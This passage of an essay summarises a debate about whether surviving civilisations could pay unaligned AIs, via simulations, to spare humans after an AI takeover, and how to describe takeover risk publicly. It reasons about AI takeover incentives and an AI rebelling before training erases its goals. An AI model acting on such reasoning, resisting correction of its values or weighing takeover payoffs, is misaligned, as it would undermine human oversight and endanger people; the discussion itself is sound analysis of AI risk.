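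Greenblatt replied that most people probably care about the real universe in particular. They would see no point in running simulations just so that more copies of themselves survive, but would find it normal to rescue aliens who would have rescued them. This describes ordinary morality well, but Greenblatt didn't claim that it holds up under scrutiny. Elsewhere in the thread, he called the wish to avoid death in base reality "kind of crazy", because the same galaxies could support many more happy simulated lives.

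### Moral limits on the payment

Matolcsi's version of the plan might create the kind of suffering it is meant to prevent, since its simulations contain societies that an AI takes over. He proposes that the survivors do everything they can to ensure that every being they create ends up happy to have been created. He would prefer the simulated humans and animals to be philosophical zombies, which behave as if conscious but experience nothing, or characters played by willing actors from outside the simulation. If the AI would notice the difference, he thinks the survivors should give the simulated people an afterlife good enough that even those who suffered badly are eventually grateful for their lives.

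The survivors would have enough resources to provide this afterlife. A million simulations of 8 billion people each would contain 8 × 10¹⁵ people, and a surviving branch with 10²¹ stars would have about 125,000 stars for each of them. But the afterlife might not be enough morally, because not everyone believes that later happiness can make up for every harm. Matolcsi mentions this problem and prefers to use actors because of it.

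The survivors could not replace the simulated AI with an unconscious actor, because a conscious AI in a lost branch would then know that its world was real and that it could safely kill everyone. They therefore have to create minds that may be able to suffer, and Matolcsi thinks they have duties even to AIs that refuse the deal. Predicting the AI without simulating it would avoid the problem, but he saw about a 50% chance that the survivors would need some kind of simulation to find out what AIs want and which of them would spare people.

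The survivors may also be unwilling to give an AI what it wants. If an AI wanted to fill space with rats on heroin, Matolcsi would have no objection and would treat it like a paperclip maximizer. But granting some other wishes on ten planets would be an atrocity, so he would have to look for a substitute, as with the AI that loved hunting foxes.

He would find it even harder to reward an AI that wanted something from the people in its own world. The survivors could not let it take away the freedom of conscious simulated people. If the people were zombies or actors, the AI might lose interest once it found out.

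Total utilitarians could also join the trade if an AI had a very bad goal. Preventing the AI from filling its entire universe with something horrifying may be worth far more to them than saving one planet. Matolcsi suggests giving such an AI quite a lot if it rewrites its code so that it will never do the worst of what it wants.

Rewarding AIs that take over might also encourage takeovers. Matolcsi adds a rule for a highly capable AI that could scheme but chooses to let its makers align it. The simulators would save a copy from before training removed its original values, then revive it outside the simulation. They would reward it at least as well as they would reward an AI that seized the world and handed it to an aligned successor. Without this rule, an AI that expected training to erase its goals might do better by rebelling first.

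### What changes today

Habryka thinks arguments like Matolcsi's are valid but do not change what anyone should do now. Trade may make success more valuable, because a humanity that controls its future has something to offer AIs in other branches. But a world where humanity succeeds is still better than one where it fails, so people should try to gain as much control over the future as possible. He does not consider working out the details of the trade a priority, and Matolcsi largely agrees.

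The trade could still change how much someone gains by preventing a takeover. Suppose she values a future that humanity controls at 100, one where people live on Earth under an AI at 80, and extinction at 0. Preventing a takeover would be worth 100 to her if every takeover led to extinction, but only 20 if the trade always worked. She would still want to prevent one, but she might think some other cause was more important. Someone who values life on Earth under an AI at 0.001 would see almost no difference.

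Habryka cares mainly about the long-term future, so his values are closer to the second case. Greenblatt says his are too, but he believes these arguments should make people with more ordinary moral views worry less about AI takeover.

Matolcsi's argument might also affect how people should live, because if an AI should suspect that it is in a simulation, so should the people around it. Some utilitarians answer that people should act as if their world were real, because then they could gain a whole universe, whereas in a simulation they might get only a server. Matolcsi doubts this, since the simulators' universe could be so much bigger that even a tiny slice of it might be worth more. But he has no good guess about what simulators would want from people beyond ordinary morality. He tentatively concludes that people shouldn't live any differently, though he finds that conclusion a little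 suspicious.

### What to tell people about a takeover

People disagreed much more sharply about what to say in public. Matolcsi ended *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* by asking people either to stop claiming there is a more than 80% chance that AI will kill literally everyone, or to explain why his argument was wrong. He was thinking especially of Soares and Yudkowsky, who he said were known for telling people that AIs would very probably kill their children.

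Matolcsi thinks that if critics' real objection is that the survivors would rather spend the resources on something else, they should admit it. In his view, these critics should tell parents that promising a billionth of humanity's future resources could make their children much safer, but that they, the critics, don't want to make that promise. He respects utilitarians who care mainly about filling the universe with good things, but thinks they should say so and stop talking about dying children.

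This is a fair challenge to anyone who could save people with such a small payment and would choose not to. It is less fair to Soares, who mainly questions whether enough humans survive to pay and whether others would outbid them.

Matolcsi still thinks people can truthfully warn that a takeover might well kill their children, because his plan doesn't prevent violence while an AI is seizing power. He recommends a statement by Christiano, who puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50%. Christiano also calls it a serious and irreversible decision that is likely to be a mistake even if fewer people die.

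Greenblatt also proposed that anyone who refutes a bad argument should mention any stronger argument that sounds similar, and should not suggest that the refutation settles the matter. He thought Soares's 2022 essay and later pieces by Soares and Yudkowsky failed on both counts.

Habryka defended the essay, saying it showed that decision theory can't give humanity a larger share of reality. He said the trade doesn't either, since the survivors buy each Earth with planets they already own. He agreed that the essay would have been better with a section on payments from surviving branches, and drafted one in his reply. Matolcsi answered that most readers would have taken the essay to mean that no trade or simulation would save them and their families. That is a different claim, and the trade could make it false even if humanity ends up with fewer planets overall.

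Habryka also objected to the wording Greenblatt and Matolcsi preferred. He thought a warning about billions of deaths made a takeover sound far less serious than it is, because a few billion people are only a few decades of population growth, while humanity would lose its entire future. He thought it was more accurate to say that everyone you know will die. He also thought it would be a bad mistake to tell people, before they understood how much they would lose, that the AI will leave them alone.

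Greenblatt agreed to add that a takeover would end humanity's control over its future. But he didn't think it was accurate to say that everyone would die, and he wasn't sure that most people would be horrified by a future in which humans kept the solar system and an AI took the rest. Habryka's objection is a good reason to mention the lost future, but it doesn't make a prediction about deaths more accurate.

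Soares considered it fair to say that AIs will kill everyone, with the caveat that aliens might pay for copies of people's minds. He was often but not always happy to include the caveat. He said that when someone tells people to wear seat belts because they could die in a crash, nobody expects her to add that death may be impossible if certain exotic theories of immortality are true.

Whether Soares can reasonably leave out the caveat depends on how likely people are to survive a takeover. He expects payments from other civilizations to make little difference to what happens to people, so he considers survival on Earth a remote possibility, like the immortality in his example. Greenblatt later estimated a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover. If that estimate is right, someone who says an AI will kill everyone is leaving out the more likely outcome.
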